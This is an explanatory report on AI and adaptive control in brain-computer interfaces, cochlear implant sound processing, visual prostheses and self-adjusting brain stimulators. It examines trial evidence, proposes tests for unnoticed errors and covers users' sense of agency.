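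UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed man moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. Supplementary data from Lee and colleagues show that in a simpler test with one block at a time, he succeeded in 10 of 32 trials with the copilot and in none of 32 without it. The other three participants succeeded in 63 of 80 trials with it and 25 of 80 without it. The researchers had turned away two other people with paraplegia after a day because their EEG did not respond strongly enough to attempted leg movements, so the results are weak evidence of how many paralysed people could use the system.

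The team took steps to rule out eye movements as the source of control. They trained the decoder on a task in which a target's position was unrelated to the movement the participant had to attempt. They then checked that the decoder's internal activity did not reliably reveal the target's position. The commands therefore probably came from attempted movement.

However, those commands needed little interpretation. The copilot looked only for the four blocks and four crosses on the table, and neighbouring blocks were at least 12 cm apart. Neither task required the man to do anything that wasn't on the copilot's list, such as nudging a block aside. In a kitchen, he might want to reach past a knife to get a cup, and an arm that grasped anything within an inch would be dangerous. A fairer test would include private instructions that the software could not anticipate and count how often it completed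 the wrong action.

*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier research in which users preferred to have more control, even though highly automated systems could outperform direct control. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, describe kitchen robots with three levels of help, from assisted steering to full automation. Choosing between levels would let someone leave the tedious part of making tea to the robot and still pour it themselves.

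### Feeling in control

A car crash in 2008 left Nancy Smith paralysed from the neck down. Years later, an implant let her play simple tunes by imagining pressing the keys of an on-screen piano. The tunes were the ones she meant to play, but she did not feel that she was playing them. In Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, she recalls that "it seemed like it knew the tune". Richard Andersen, who led the trial, explains that the system could detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to.

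People can also feel in control of a device when their brain activity has no effect on it. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, asked 15 healthy volunteers to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping one hand. After each trial, the volunteers reported whether they had felt in control. In the first of two experiments, they said yes in 84% of trials when the cursor followed their decoded brain activity without an added delay, and in 20% to 34% when the researchers reversed its direction. They also said yes in about 39% of trials in which the cursor moved at random, regardless of their brain activity.

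In a study by Evans and colleagues, how much control participants said they felt depended mainly on how much of the time the cursor moved in the instructed direction. How well the decoder read their brain activity explained almost none of the remaining variation. A copilot that pulls a cursor towards the right target could therefore make its user feel more in control while doing more of the steering. The participants were beginners using a slow and unreliable device, and an experienced user might be less easily misled.

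Misleading feedback can also affect skill. *Mine Works Better*, a paper on BCIs in virtual reality, describes an experiment in which feedback exaggerated people's success at imagined movements. Those who had been struggling improved, but those who had been doing well got worse.

Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, studied a paralysed man who was an expert user of an implant that moved his hand by stimulating his arm muscles. The researchers sometimes made the hand do the opposite of the decoded movement, opening when it should have closed. They also showed him a virtual hand that moved correctly or in reverse, and then asked whether he had generated the movement. He consistently said yes when both hands followed the decoded command and no when both did the opposite. When only one hand followed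 the command, his answers varied, and the timing of a slow brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement helped to predict them.

Researchers can also measure the sense of control indirectly, without asking about it. The same man watched a rotating clock and reported when his hand had moved. His reports were about 498 milliseconds too early for movements he had initiated, compared with 384 milliseconds for movements the researchers triggered. This method could be useful with participants who want to please the researchers, but it still measures how an action feels rather than who caused it.

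Companies will soon have to decide how much control their devices should take over from users. Synchron, a BCI company, told Scientific American that it can detect a brain signal just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. Correcting the mistake automatically would be faster, but the device would act for the user before they knew anything was wrong. Matt Angle, who runs the BCI company Paradromics, wonders whether people who hand over control will feel that the action isn't theirs or will "just begin to feel that that was what they wanted". The experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests that people may come to feel the action was their own, at least when they get the result they were aiming for.

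### Message-passing tests

In the early 1990s, many teachers and carers took up facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while they type. Some people who had never spoken appeared to write fluent sentences. The helpers believed they were only steadying the hand.

Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz tested facilitated communication (FC) in 1993 with 12 people from an autism programme and nine facilitators. According to their abstract, reproduced by SUNY Cortland, in one condition only the typist saw a picture of a familiar object. In another, the typist and facilitator each saw a picture, and sometimes the pictures differed. When they differed, the only correct labels were for pictures the facilitators had seen. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the method, adds that none of the 180 trials produced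 a clearly correct answer for the typist's picture. The facilitators had expected to prove that the method worked and did not realise that they were choosing the words.

In a message-passing test, researchers give a message only to the disabled person and check whether it appears in the answer produced with the helper. The test works only if the helper cannot know the answer. Rom Houben, a man with a brain injury who was supposedly writing a novel through a facilitator, had passed an earlier, less rigorous test involving car keys. KPBS (2010) reported that Steven Laureys and his team later sent the facilitator out of the room before showing Houben the objects. When the facilitator returned to help him answer, Houben failed to identify an apple.

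Later reviews reached the same conclusion. *Facilitated communication and authorship* found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control", and Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues found nothing to change that conclusion in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*. The best recent evidence for the method concerns writing style. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of both the typist's and the facilitator's style, but acknowledges that these cannot show who supplied the content. Style would be even weaker evidence that a speech BCI's user chose the words, because a language model trained on its user's old messages, as Tobias Weinberg's was, could imitate the user's style in a sentence the user never intended.

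### Testing authorship in a BCI

Prompted trials already show that the software in speech BCIs does not write everything, unlike the facilitators in facilitated communication. In these trials, the participant sees a sentence that the decoder has no access to, and the device reproduces most of it. Harrell's device got about 97.5% of the words right, which no language model could do by guessing.

The language model could still be choosing some of the words. Average accuracy is a poor test of this, because Willett and colleagues took their test sentences from recorded conversations, and the language prior was probably right about most of them. Researchers could adapt Wheeler's most revealing condition by giving the user and the language model different information. They could fill the model's conversation history with talk about either fruit or zoos, then show the user a picture of a bear. "Bear"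 and "pear" differ by one sound, and the lips make both sounds in nearly the same way. If the device outputs "pear" more often after talk about fruit than after talk about zoos, the difference measures how often context overrides the user.

Testers should prompt users with pictures and remove the pictures before the user tries to speak. Kunz and colleagues found that the electrodes also respond to words people hear or silently read, so a device might decode a spoken or written prompt even if the user doesn't intend to say it. Testers should also run each recording through the decoder without the language model, as Nagarajan suggests, to distinguish sounds the decoder misread from words the language model guessed wrongly. They would need many trials, because a language model that changes one word in 50 is much harder to detect than a facilitator who chooses every word.

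The same design would suit a chatbot that drafts whole replies. Scientific American describes a Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak and uses Grok, a chatbot, to suggest replies, which he can voice at normal conversational speed. Researchers could tell him privately that dinner is cancelled and have a friend ask him about it. If he replies that he is looking forward to dinner, the chatbot probably supplied the content. But he might have known that the reply was wrong and sent it anyway because correcting it would take too long. To find out, the researchers would have to ask him afterwards, without the chatbot drafting his answer.

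## Listening tests of AI sound processing in cochlear implants

If a cochlear implant's processor removes the sound of a doorbell, the wearer has no way of knowing that the bell rang. Listening tests could reveal such losses because the researchers choose the sounds and so know what the wearer should have heard. Prompted trials work for speech BCIs for the same reason.

### Why the processor has to choose

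An implant has between 4 and 22 electrodes, which Altieri (2017), in *Environmental Sound Training in Cochlear Implant Users*, compares to less than 1% of the hair cells in a healthy inner ear. It turns sound into electrical pulses in four steps:

1. A microphone picks up the sound.
2. A bank of filters splits it into frequency bands, roughly one for each electrode.
3. The processor extracts each band's envelope, the slow rise and fall of its loudness, and usually discards the faster vibrations.
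4. It selects the strongest bands and sends pulses to the matching electrodes, which stimulate the auditory nerve.

More than a million people have benefited from these devices, according to *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, but current spreads between neighbouring electrodes and blurs the bands together. The selection in the fourth step also discards much of the sound. Most of the people tested in *TokenSE* (Chiang and Hansen, 2026) had processors that picked 8 of about 22 bands, several hundred times a second. If a friend's voice is strongest in eight bands while a phone rings quietly in a ninth, the phone disappears until the friend pauses, even without AI. AI processing comes before this selection and changes which sounds are loud enough to be selected.

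### Classifying the scene and steering the microphones

The Kanso 3, a processor made by the company Cochlear, sorts the wearer's surroundings into six scenes: speech, speech in noise, noise, quiet, wind and music. It has two microphones, and a feature called ForwardFocus compares their signals to estimate which sounds come from behind, then turns those sounds down. The automatic version turns them down most in the noise and speech-in-noise scenes, and least in the quiet, speech and music scenes.

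*Improved Speech Recognition with Automated ForwardFocus in Cochlear Kanso 3 Sound Processor* (Jones, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested automated ForwardFocus with 17 adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak. Sentences came from the front and four competing talkers from behind. With the feature on, participants could understand half of the speech at a signal-to-noise ratio 2.00 decibels (dB) lower than with the feature off, which means they tolerated about 58% more noise power. With babble from both sides and behind, the improvement was 1.43 dB. Cochlear funded the study and employed its authors, but the study compared each participant's results with the feature on and off, and the findings resemble earlier findings for the manual version.

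However, everything the participants were supposed to hear came from the front, and everything behind them counted as noise. The test therefore couldn't detect any harm from making a voice behind them quieter, such as a waiter asking about a nut allergy. Vishal Choudhari, an engineer who works on brain-controlled hearing, told DW that people turn their heads, switch attention and listen to others without looking at them. *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition* (Folkeard, Ashkanichenarlogh et al., 2026) tested a hearing aid with the talker at the side as well as in front. Implant makers could test both positions too, and also place the talker behind the listener.

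### Removing noise and echo

Many noise-suppressing networks apply a mask. After training on mixtures of speech and noise, the network receives the strength of the sound at each frequency and estimates how much of it to keep. For example, it might multiply the strength by 0.9 at a frequency dominated by a voice and by 0.1 at one dominated by a fan. *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening* describes a commercial hearing aid whose network trained on 22 million sound samples and applies a mask to 64 frequencies.

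*DNN-Based Noise Reduction Significantly Improves Bimodal Benefit in Background Noise* tested 11 people who had an implant in one ear and wore a hearing aid in the other. In noise, adding a hearing aid with a deep neural network gave an average benefit of 40%, compared with 21% for a conventional hearing aid. Some participants scored close to the maximum, so the test may have understated the difference. The study did not change the implant's sound processing.

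Echo is a particular problem for implant wearers because it fills the gaps between syllables and flattens the envelope they rely on. *A Novel Artificial-Intelligence-Based Reverberation-Reduction Algorithm for Cochlear Implants Enhances Speech Intelligibility* (Langerak, Stronks and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to take speech with echo and estimate how strong each frequency would be without the echo. A filter uses that estimate to predict the echo from earlier sound and subtract it.

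Fifteen implant users listened to Dutch sentences with enough simulated echo that each person understood about half. The method improved their scores by 11 percentage points, or 17 with a second filter, and made no significant difference to speech without echo. It worked even though the network was trained on American English, and it also helped with echoes longer than those in the training data. But the researchers processed the sentences in advance and added no other noise. The method also works less well when the listener moves their head suddenly, as people do in conversation.

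Older noise reduction made listening more comfortable without improving word recognition, according to *Hearing Smarter*, an October 2026 review of AI in hearing devices. The review found that deep networks can improve recognition for people with hearing loss, sometimes even in noises absent from training. Chiang and Hansen warn that networks trained on a limited set of recordings often do badly with unfamiliar noises and echoes, and that the distortion some networks introduce can outweigh the benefit of removing noise. The two accounts are compatible, since a network's performance in a new noise probably depends on how varied its training was. A good result in café babble is therefore weak evidence that a network will work well in a workshop or a swimming pool.

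### Rebuilding speech instead of filtering it

In Chiang and Hansen's system, TokenSE, an encoder compresses the noisy recording, and a network predicts which codes would represent the same speech without noise or echo. The network chooses these codes from four codebooks of 1,024 entries each. A decoder then builds a new recording from them, so the output is not a filtered version of the original sound.

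Six implant users typed the words they heard. When speech and noise were equally strong, TokenSE raised the share of words they recognised by 47 percentage points over the unprocessed sound. When the speech was 5 dB stronger, the gain was 30 points, which was not statistically significant in such a small group. With both noise and echo, the gain was 38 points. All the noises and rooms came from collections the researchers had not used in training. But the version they tested uses sound from later in the recording, so it couldn't run live. A version that doesn't use later sound scored slightly lower on automated measures of quality, and the researchers did not test it with implant users.

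A mask's errors are mostly lost sounds, but a generative system like TokenSE can also replace sounds with wrong ones. Chiang and Hansen acknowledge that generative models can confuse phonemes in difficult conditions and produce voice-like sounds that nobody made. If a passing lorry drowns out the end of "fifteen", the software might produce a clear "fifty". The wearer would have no reason to question it, as with the fluent errors of speech BCIs.

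The large gains suggest that such substitutions did not cancel out the benefit, but do not show how often substitutions happened. The word recognition rate counts a wrong word and a blank the same way. The automated quality score doesn't compare the output with the original recording, so a clean recording of the wrong word could score well. Researchers could count wrong words and blanks separately, and ask listeners how sure they were of each answer.

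### Following the listener's attention

None of these methods can detect which of two people the wearer wants to hear. Choudhari, Nima Mesgarani and colleagues at Columbia University and several hospitals tried to detect this from brain activity. They tested four epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains, according to a press release, Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026). While two conversations played at once, software used each patient's brain activity to reconstruct the rhythm of the speech they were following. It compared the result with both conversations and turned up the closer match by several decibels.

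The system identified the right conversation between 72.0% and 90.3% of the time; at the lower figure, it would be wrong for about 17 seconds in every minute. The patients still understood more with less effort and preferred the adjusted sound. In *Closing the Loop on the Cocktail Party Effect*, Li and He (2026) note that comprehension got worse when the researchers reversed the volume changes, which is good evidence that the direction of the changes mattered.

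This is only indirect evidence for people with implants. People with hearing loss also benefited from the adjusted recordings, but they did not control the system with their own brain signals. The software also received the two conversations as separate recordings, but in a restaurant it would have to separate the voices first. Electrodes on the scalp are more practical but pick up weaker signals. *From Physical Replacement to Biological Symbiosis* cites research showing that attention decoding is at least feasible with electrodes around the ear.

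The wearer's attention is a better guide to what she wants to hear than the direction she is facing, but it is still imperfect. An argument at the next table may distract her even if she does not want to hear more of it. Turning up the wrong voice could also make it harder to ignore, and the next brain recording would then make the choice look correct. Li and He recommend measuring how often such systems switch wrongly and how quickly they recover. They also suggest limiting volume changes and suspending them when the signal is uncertain.

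*Brain-Controlled Hearing System Proves Itself in First Human Studies*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that one volunteer accused the researchers of secretly adjusting the volume when her own brain activity was controlling it. Some volunteers in a study by Evans and colleagues made the opposite mistake, believing they controlled a cursor when they did not.

In Scientific American's *Brain-Controlled Hearing Aids Could Cut through Crowd Noise*, the engineer Mario Svirsky imagines a phone app that shows an icon for each talker and lets the wearer choose which one to amplify. Using the app would interrupt a conversation, but the remaining icons would show the wearer which talkers the software had turned down.

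### What satisfaction ratings miss

Wearers generally like their processors. Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *New Study Examines Satisfaction and Daily Use Among Cochlear Implant Users* (2026) reports high satisfaction among 861 people in Germany and the United Kingdom, especially those who wore their devices longer each day. In the Kanso 3 study, 16 of the 17 participants were satisfied with the sound quality of the automatic program. These ratings are good evidence about comfort, but they don't measure the loss of sounds that wearers never knew were there.

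Ratings can be misleading even for sounds people do hear. Chiang and Hansen also tested an older noise filter, which tends to remove some speech along with the noise. When the speech was 5 dB stronger than the noise, the six listeners rated the filtered sound better than the unprocessed sound but understood slightly fewer words with the filter. A manufacturer that relied on ratings would therefore have kept it.

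Cochlear implant users had trouble recognizing warning sounds long before deep networks were used to process sound. *Toward a Nonspeech Test of Auditory Cognition* reports that many users can't identify a car horn or running water, and may dismiss meaningful sounds as background noise. Shafiro, Luzum and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research on such sounds in *Perception of Environmental Sounds in Cochlear Implant Users*. *Unilateral Versus Bilateral Cochlear Implants in Adults* summarizes their review as finding that identification was generally poor and did not clearly improve after implantation.

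More electrodes may not help wearers identify everyday sounds. *Beyond speech perception* describes simulations in which people stopped improving at this task beyond about eight frequency channels, fewer than modern processors have. Training wearers can help quickly, but only with sounds that reach them, and a network trained to output clean speech is penalised during its training for letting a siren through.

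*Design and Integration of Alert Signal Detector and Separator* proposes a separate detector for alarms and sirens in hearing devices. This would help with the sounds it is designed to detect, but those might not include a pan boiling over or a child crying upstairs. Researchers could directly measure how often the processing makes wearers miss sounds. They would play sentences in front of a wearer and an occasional horn, alarm or call of her name from behind, first with the processing on and then with it off. She would press a button whenever she noticed one of the sounds from behind. The studies by Jones, Langerak, Chiang and their colleagues did not include such a test, although it would need little more than an extra loudspeaker.

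### Children and default settings

An adult who lost his hearing at 50 may notice that a street has become oddly quiet because he remembers how one sounds, but a child who was born deaf and received an implant as a baby has nothing to compare it with. The Kanso 3 study enrolled only adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak, and five of the six people in the TokenSE test had also lost their hearing after learning to speak. These results therefore provide little evidence about how such processing affects a developing child. *Environmental Sounds Recognition in Children with Cochlear Implants* noted that few studies had examined how well children with implants identify everyday sounds.

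Children also learn some language by overhearing other people. Turning down voices from behind might help a girl follow her teacher in a noisy classroom but keep her from hearing her parents talk to each other at home. Advanced Bionics, which sells a processor designed for children, says children's listening needs differ from adults'. This is a good reason to test children's settings separately, especially since a young child can't tell an audiologist what is missing.

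Responsibility for an adult's settings is divided among the manufacturer, which defines the scenes and what counts as noise, the audiologist, who sets up the programs, and the wearer, who can switch between them. In practice, the default matters most. To argue for automation, Jones and colleagues cite a study in which implant users with one program for quiet and another for noise switched less than once a day and used the intended program only 60% of the time. Of the 15 people asked, 10 preferred automatic switching.

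But the intended program was the one designed for that environment, which is not necessarily the one the wearer wanted. A man who leaves the quiet program on in a café may want to hear the whole room. Automation is a sensible default for people who don't want to manage settings, provided an audiologist first shows them what it removes and they can easily turn it off.

Cochlear (2025) announced US approval of the first implant with upgradeable firmware, the software built into the device. Upgrades have a limited effect on the choices described here, which mostly take place in the external processor, a part wearers could already replace. Cochlear explains that the implant also stores the wearer's hearing settings, so a new processor can copy them without a clinic appointment. This preserves settings the wearer is used to, but it also removes an occasion for an audiologist to check whether they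 are still suitable.

Updates matter more when the whole device is inside the body. The Hearing Review's *Med-El Launches TICI Unico, a Totally Invisible Cochlear Implant* (2026) reports the September launch of an implant with no external parts. Its wearer can't put an old processor back on to compare it with the new one. Manufacturers of such implants should let wearers return to the previous version after an update, at least for a trial period, whatever approval regulators require for the update.

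### Simplified scenes in visual prostheses

Retinal implants stimulate surviving cells in the eye to produce spots of light called phosphenes. The picture is so crude that showing everything the camera sees can make it unreadable, and researchers have tried using AI to show less. *Semantic and structural image segmentation for prosthetic vision* (2018) describes networks that pick out important objects and the edges of the walls and floor in a camera image of a room, and display those as phosphenes.

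*Deep Learning–Based Scene Simplification for Bionic Vision* (2021) compared several ways of simplifying outdoor scenes. One network highlighted the parts of the image most likely to attract attention, another showed distance, and a third outlined objects. Outlining objects appeared to help people understand the scenes best. The participants were sighted people looking at simulated phosphenes, so the study does not show whether the method would help a blind person who has an implant, a cane and years of practice at getting around. Some users also lost support for their retinal implants when the manufacturer abandoned the devices.

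Simplifying a visual scene creates the same problem as suppressing noise. If the software outlines people and cars but not a low branch, the branch looks like empty space, and the wearer may walk into it more confidently than if the picture were blurred. Omissions are easier to check for in vision than in hearing, though, because a sighted helper can compare the camera image with the simplified picture and point out what is missing.

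## Clinical trials of brain stimulators that adjust themselves

Researchers have to judge an adaptive brain stimulator by its effects on the people who use it, because it has no camera image that a helper could check. The largest trials measure how well those people move and provide much less evidence about whether the device changes anything else.

### From a brain rhythm to a current

Medtronic's stimulator, which the main Parkinson's trials used, works in four steps:

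1. Electrodes record electrical activity in the part of the brain they stimulate.
2. The device measures how strong that activity is around one frequency, usually in the beta range, which a clinician has picked for that patient.
3. It compares the result with one or two thresholds.
4. It raises, lowers or holds the current, between an upper and a lower limit that the clinician has set.

*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes two rules for the last two steps. Under the single-threshold rule, the current rises to its upper limit within a quarter of a second when beta stays above the threshold, and drops to its lower limit just as fast when beta falls. This is meant to shorten the long bursts of beta that accompany symptoms. Under the dual-threshold rule, the device gradually raises the current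 while beta is above the upper threshold, lowers it while beta is below the lower one, and holds it steady in between. Increases take 2.5 minutes and decreases take 5, which is slow enough to follow a patient's tablets as they take effect and wear off.

The limits on the current matter as much as the thresholds. Some earlier studies let the current fall to zero, and in at least one, symptoms sometimes came back. Clinicians now set the lower limit at a current that still gives acceptable relief, which leaves a narrow range. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025), the upper and lower limits were 0.58 milliamps apart on average, for patients whose earlier constant current had averaged about 2 milliamps.

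The clinician sets the thresholds too, and the software never changes them. Koeglsperger and colleagues treat machine learning as a future step that could, for example, combine several brain signals into a better estimate of a patient's symptoms.

A better estimate would be useful, because differences in beta explain only about 17% to 20% of the differences in symptom severity between patients. A stimulator has to follow one patient's symptoms from hour to hour, and that figure doesn't show how well beta tracks them. But beta is a poor guide to tremor, and its links with mood and thinking are weak and inconsistent. If extra current made a man irritable, his beta rhythm might not change, in which case the rule wouldn't lower the current.

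### ADAPT-PD

The main evidence for adaptive deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease comes from ADAPT-PD, a Medtronic-sponsored trial. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The trial enrolled 68 people in North America and Europe who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Those who tolerated both adaptive modes spent 30 days at home with each, in random order and without knowing which was running. Those who tolerated only one mode tested that one. Afterwards, participants could keep using an adaptive mode for another ten months.

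Participants kept diaries of how many hours a day their symptoms were well controlled without troublesome dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that too much medication or current can cause. Of the 40 people who tested the dual-threshold mode, 91% met the trial's goal, as did 79% of the 35 who tested the single-threshold mode.

Those percentages are the share of patients who avoided losing too many good hours compared with continuous stimulation, not the share who improved. The researchers had planned to allow a loss of up to one standard deviation, but the reported percentages use a limit of two hours a day that they set after the fact. A patient who lost an hour and a half of good time every day would have met that limit. The result shows that, by this standard, adaptive stimulation didn't make most of these patients much worse.

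According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, people in the dual-threshold mode gained an average of about 1.4 good hours a day (standard deviation 3 hours). Twenty-two did better than on continuous stimulation and 13 did worse. In the single-threshold mode, 13 did better and 16 did worse. The 1.4-hour gain is near the smallest that patients would find worthwhile, and the reviewers think a clinician could often achieve about as much by reprogramming an ordinary stimulator.

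Participants' expectations could explain some of this result, because they knew when they had switched from continuous stimulation to something newer, even though they didn't know which adaptive mode they had. About a third of those enrolled never reached the analysis, because their brain signal was too weak or they couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation. The 91 per cent figure represents about 36 of 40 people, or roughly half of the 68 who enrolled.

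The participants were already doing well, and their clinicians had already tuned the continuous setting, so it was a demanding comparison with limited room for improvement. But the results can't show how the device would suit somebody who has just had the surgery, or somebody whose continuous stimulation has never worked properly.

The trial's results on physical safety are more reassuring. The device caused no serious adverse events, and all but one of the side effects from stimulation resolved while clinicians were still adjusting the settings. Of the participants who continued for the longer period, 66% reported steadier symptoms, although their quality-of-life scores didn't change. People who went back to continuous stimulation left the study, so the long-term figures come mostly from people who liked the adaptive mode.

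Busch and colleagues followed eight patients in Berlin as they switched to the commercial dual-threshold mode. The patients rated themselves at home for about two weeks on each kind of stimulation, and their average well-being score rose from 5.9 to 6.7. Movement also seemed to improve, but the change was not statistically significant. Six of the eight stayed on the adaptive mode.

These patients also knew which mode they had, and they answered only about half of the questionnaires. Each had 4 to 13 programming visits, and that much specialist attention might improve anyone's treatment. One patient quit before the programming was finished because the visits were too much trouble for the benefit they offered.

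### When the signal isn't the brain

The device's proxy is electrical power around a certain frequency, which is a cruder measure than the beta rhythm and can also come from sources outside the brain.

*Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?* (Sousa and Tinkhauser, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man in Switzerland whose stimulator was placed in the left side of his chest so that it wouldn't interfere with his tennis forehand. The electrodes picked up his heartbeat, which appeared in the live signal as regular peaks at 89 per minute. In single-threshold mode, these peaks repeatedly triggered stimulation.

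Two simple tests exposed the fault. The peaks shrank when the man raised his arms, which moves the stimulator away from the heart, and they became smaller and slower when he took a deep breath and held it. The device's long-term log might not have revealed the fault, because the heart's activity and the beta rhythm both fall at night and rise with exercise. Someone who read only the log could have thought the stimulator was correctly turning itself down at bedtime.

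Sousa and Tinkhauser recommend checking every patient's recordings for heartbeat signals, and note that implanting on the right side is generally better. One check may not be enough. *Medtronic Percept™ recorded LFP pre-processing to remove noise and cardiac signals* reports heartbeats in the recordings of half the participants who had newer electrodes, and most of these first appeared around 15 months into the study. The electrodes were in a different part of the brain from those used for Parkinson's disease, so the rate may be different in Parkinson's patients.

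Movement can cause a worse problem, in which the device keeps adding current as the patient gets worse. Normally, more current weakens the beta rhythm, and the device then stops adding current. But the involuntary movements of dyskinesia shake the wires and produce a false signal that the device treats as strong beta. The device follows its rule and adds current, which can worsen the dyskinesia and increase the false signal.

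Four of the eight patients in Berlin had spells of dyskinesia even though their stimulators seemed to be adapting properly. Busch and colleagues asked patients to mark such episodes on the device's log, which showed when to look. They then recorded one patient walking and resting in the clinic. Power rose across a wide range of frequencies while he or she walked, and most of the increase was artefact. They made three changes:

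- The device took its signal only from the side of the brain with less artefact, and used it to control both sides.
- They lowered the upper limit, so that a false alarm could add less current.
- They made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding, which filters out short disturbances.

Each fix has a disadvantage: the second side no longer has its own signal, less current is available when the patient needs it, and the device reacts more slowly to real beta activity.

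Even with a clean signal, the controller's settings can be wrong. In 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres, the first settings left the current stuck at one of its limits. In three, the beta rhythm drifted over several days, so thresholds that were initially correct could become wrong. Clinicians corrected these faults by hand. A more capable program might do so automatically, but it would need to distinguish drift in the disease from drift in the recording.

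### Stimulators that recognise walking

Two studies published in June 2026 add more learning in order to treat walking, which continuous stimulation often fails to help.

*Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* describes a device that changes its current within each walking step. Researchers searched every recording site and frequencies from 2.5 to 50 cycles per second in each of five patients for the signal that best showed when a leg was swinging. In one patient, the best signal for one side was at 42 to 44 cycles per second, well outside the beta range. The researchers loaded a simple classifier into the stimulator, which varied the current between half and all of the patient's usual level.

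Three of the patients tried two adaptive versions and continuous stimulation at home, each for eight to ten days. Neither they nor the researchers assessing them knew which was running. The patients fell less often with adaptive stimulation. The trial was too small and short to establish how large the benefit is, but it shows that researchers can keep patients from knowing which type of stimulation they are receiving, which ADAPT-PD did not do.

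In *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease*, Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to tell whether a person was sitting, standing or walking, based on activity in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target for Parkinson's stimulators. The device could then switch between one setting for stiffness and tremor and another for walking. Thirty-five people took part, but most only provided recordings. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of the therapy itself in everyday settings as a proof of concept in three people.

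Medication and stimulation together greatly reduced the differences in brain activity between sitting, standing and walking, which makes these activities harder to recognise in treated patients. Mistakes would also create a new risk, because a setting the clinician had approved could be applied at the wrong time. If the software misclassified a woman waiting at a kerb as sitting, she could step into the road with the wrong setting.

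### From seizures to moods

In epilepsy, the signal that triggers stimulation is part of the disease itself. According to *Bioelectronic Medicine*, a responsive neurostimulator detects the abnormal electrical activity that accompanies seizures and stimulates the tissue underneath to disrupt it. Patients and families can usually count seizures. Fleeting and colleagues report a study of 324 patients by the manufacturer, NeuroPace, in which seizures had fallen by a median of 82% after three years. An earlier study found a reduction of about 44% after one year and 75% by the ninth, according to *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation*. These figures compare patients with their own past, so they may include some improvement that would have happened anyway.

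Depression has no established brain signal that a stimulator can respond to. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021) had to find one for their patient, a 36-year-old woman whom drugs and electroconvulsive therapy had not helped. She rated her mood 335 times over ten days while temporary electrodes recorded from several parts of her brain. Machine learning models identified her worse periods with 77% accuracy from fast activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion.

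The permanent implant, made by NeuroPace, used a simple threshold. Whenever the amygdala signal crossed it, the device sent six seconds of current to a region connected with reward. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 within 12 days. Some months later it was below 10, which counts as remission.

In earlier tests, she had preferred stimulation at the site she found "pleasurable/energizing", so her ratings may have partly reflected a pleasant sensation rather than recovery. Two facts count against this. The researchers chose a current too weak for her to notice, and the improvement lasted. But she was only one patient, her clinicians sometimes knew which setting she was on, and the scores depended heavily on her own reports.

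Scangos and colleagues also capped the device at 300 bursts a day to protect the patient's sleep. Over two months it had detected the signal an average of 468 times a day, so with the cap, many detections on a typical day would not trigger a burst. A limit on the size of each burst would not have limited the number of bursts.

A larger and more automated attempt came from Zhejiang University in November 2026. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients into remission* (2026) reports results for DeepAxtiv, a closed-loop system for treatment-resistant depression. There was no control group, and the results have not been published in a paper. A Chinese news report, *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破* (邹, 2026), describes separate components for selecting a target in the brain, estimating symptoms and optimising the stimulation. It compares the 83% remission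 rate with an average of about 41% for earlier brain stimulation, but with only six patients, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

There is good reason to wait for a controlled trial. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* reports that initial studies of brain stimulation for depression looked promising, but two large trials were stopped early because stimulated patients were doing no better than controls. The usual explanation is that patients differ and need personal targets and timing, which is the argument for stimulators that adjust themselves. That may be right, but the trials could also have failed because hope and close attention had produced much of the initial improvement.

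### What the trials left out

The main outcomes of the Parkinson's trials were movement, side effects and energy use. None of the trials was designed to measure sense of agency, personality or impulse control. If a patient became reckless, this would appear in the results only when someone noticed it and recorded it as a side effect.

One experiment suggests that these omissions matter. Fleeting and colleagues describe work by Valerie Voon's team with nine Parkinson's patients who played a card game for stakes. When theta, a slow rhythm in the subthalamic nucleus, rose well above its resting level, the device stimulated for one second. The patients took fewer risks than they did without stimulation. The experiment used theta rather than beta, and very short bursts, so it was not a test of beta-driven treatment. But it shows that automatically stimulating a nucleus that Parkinson's devices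 already target can change a person's decisions.

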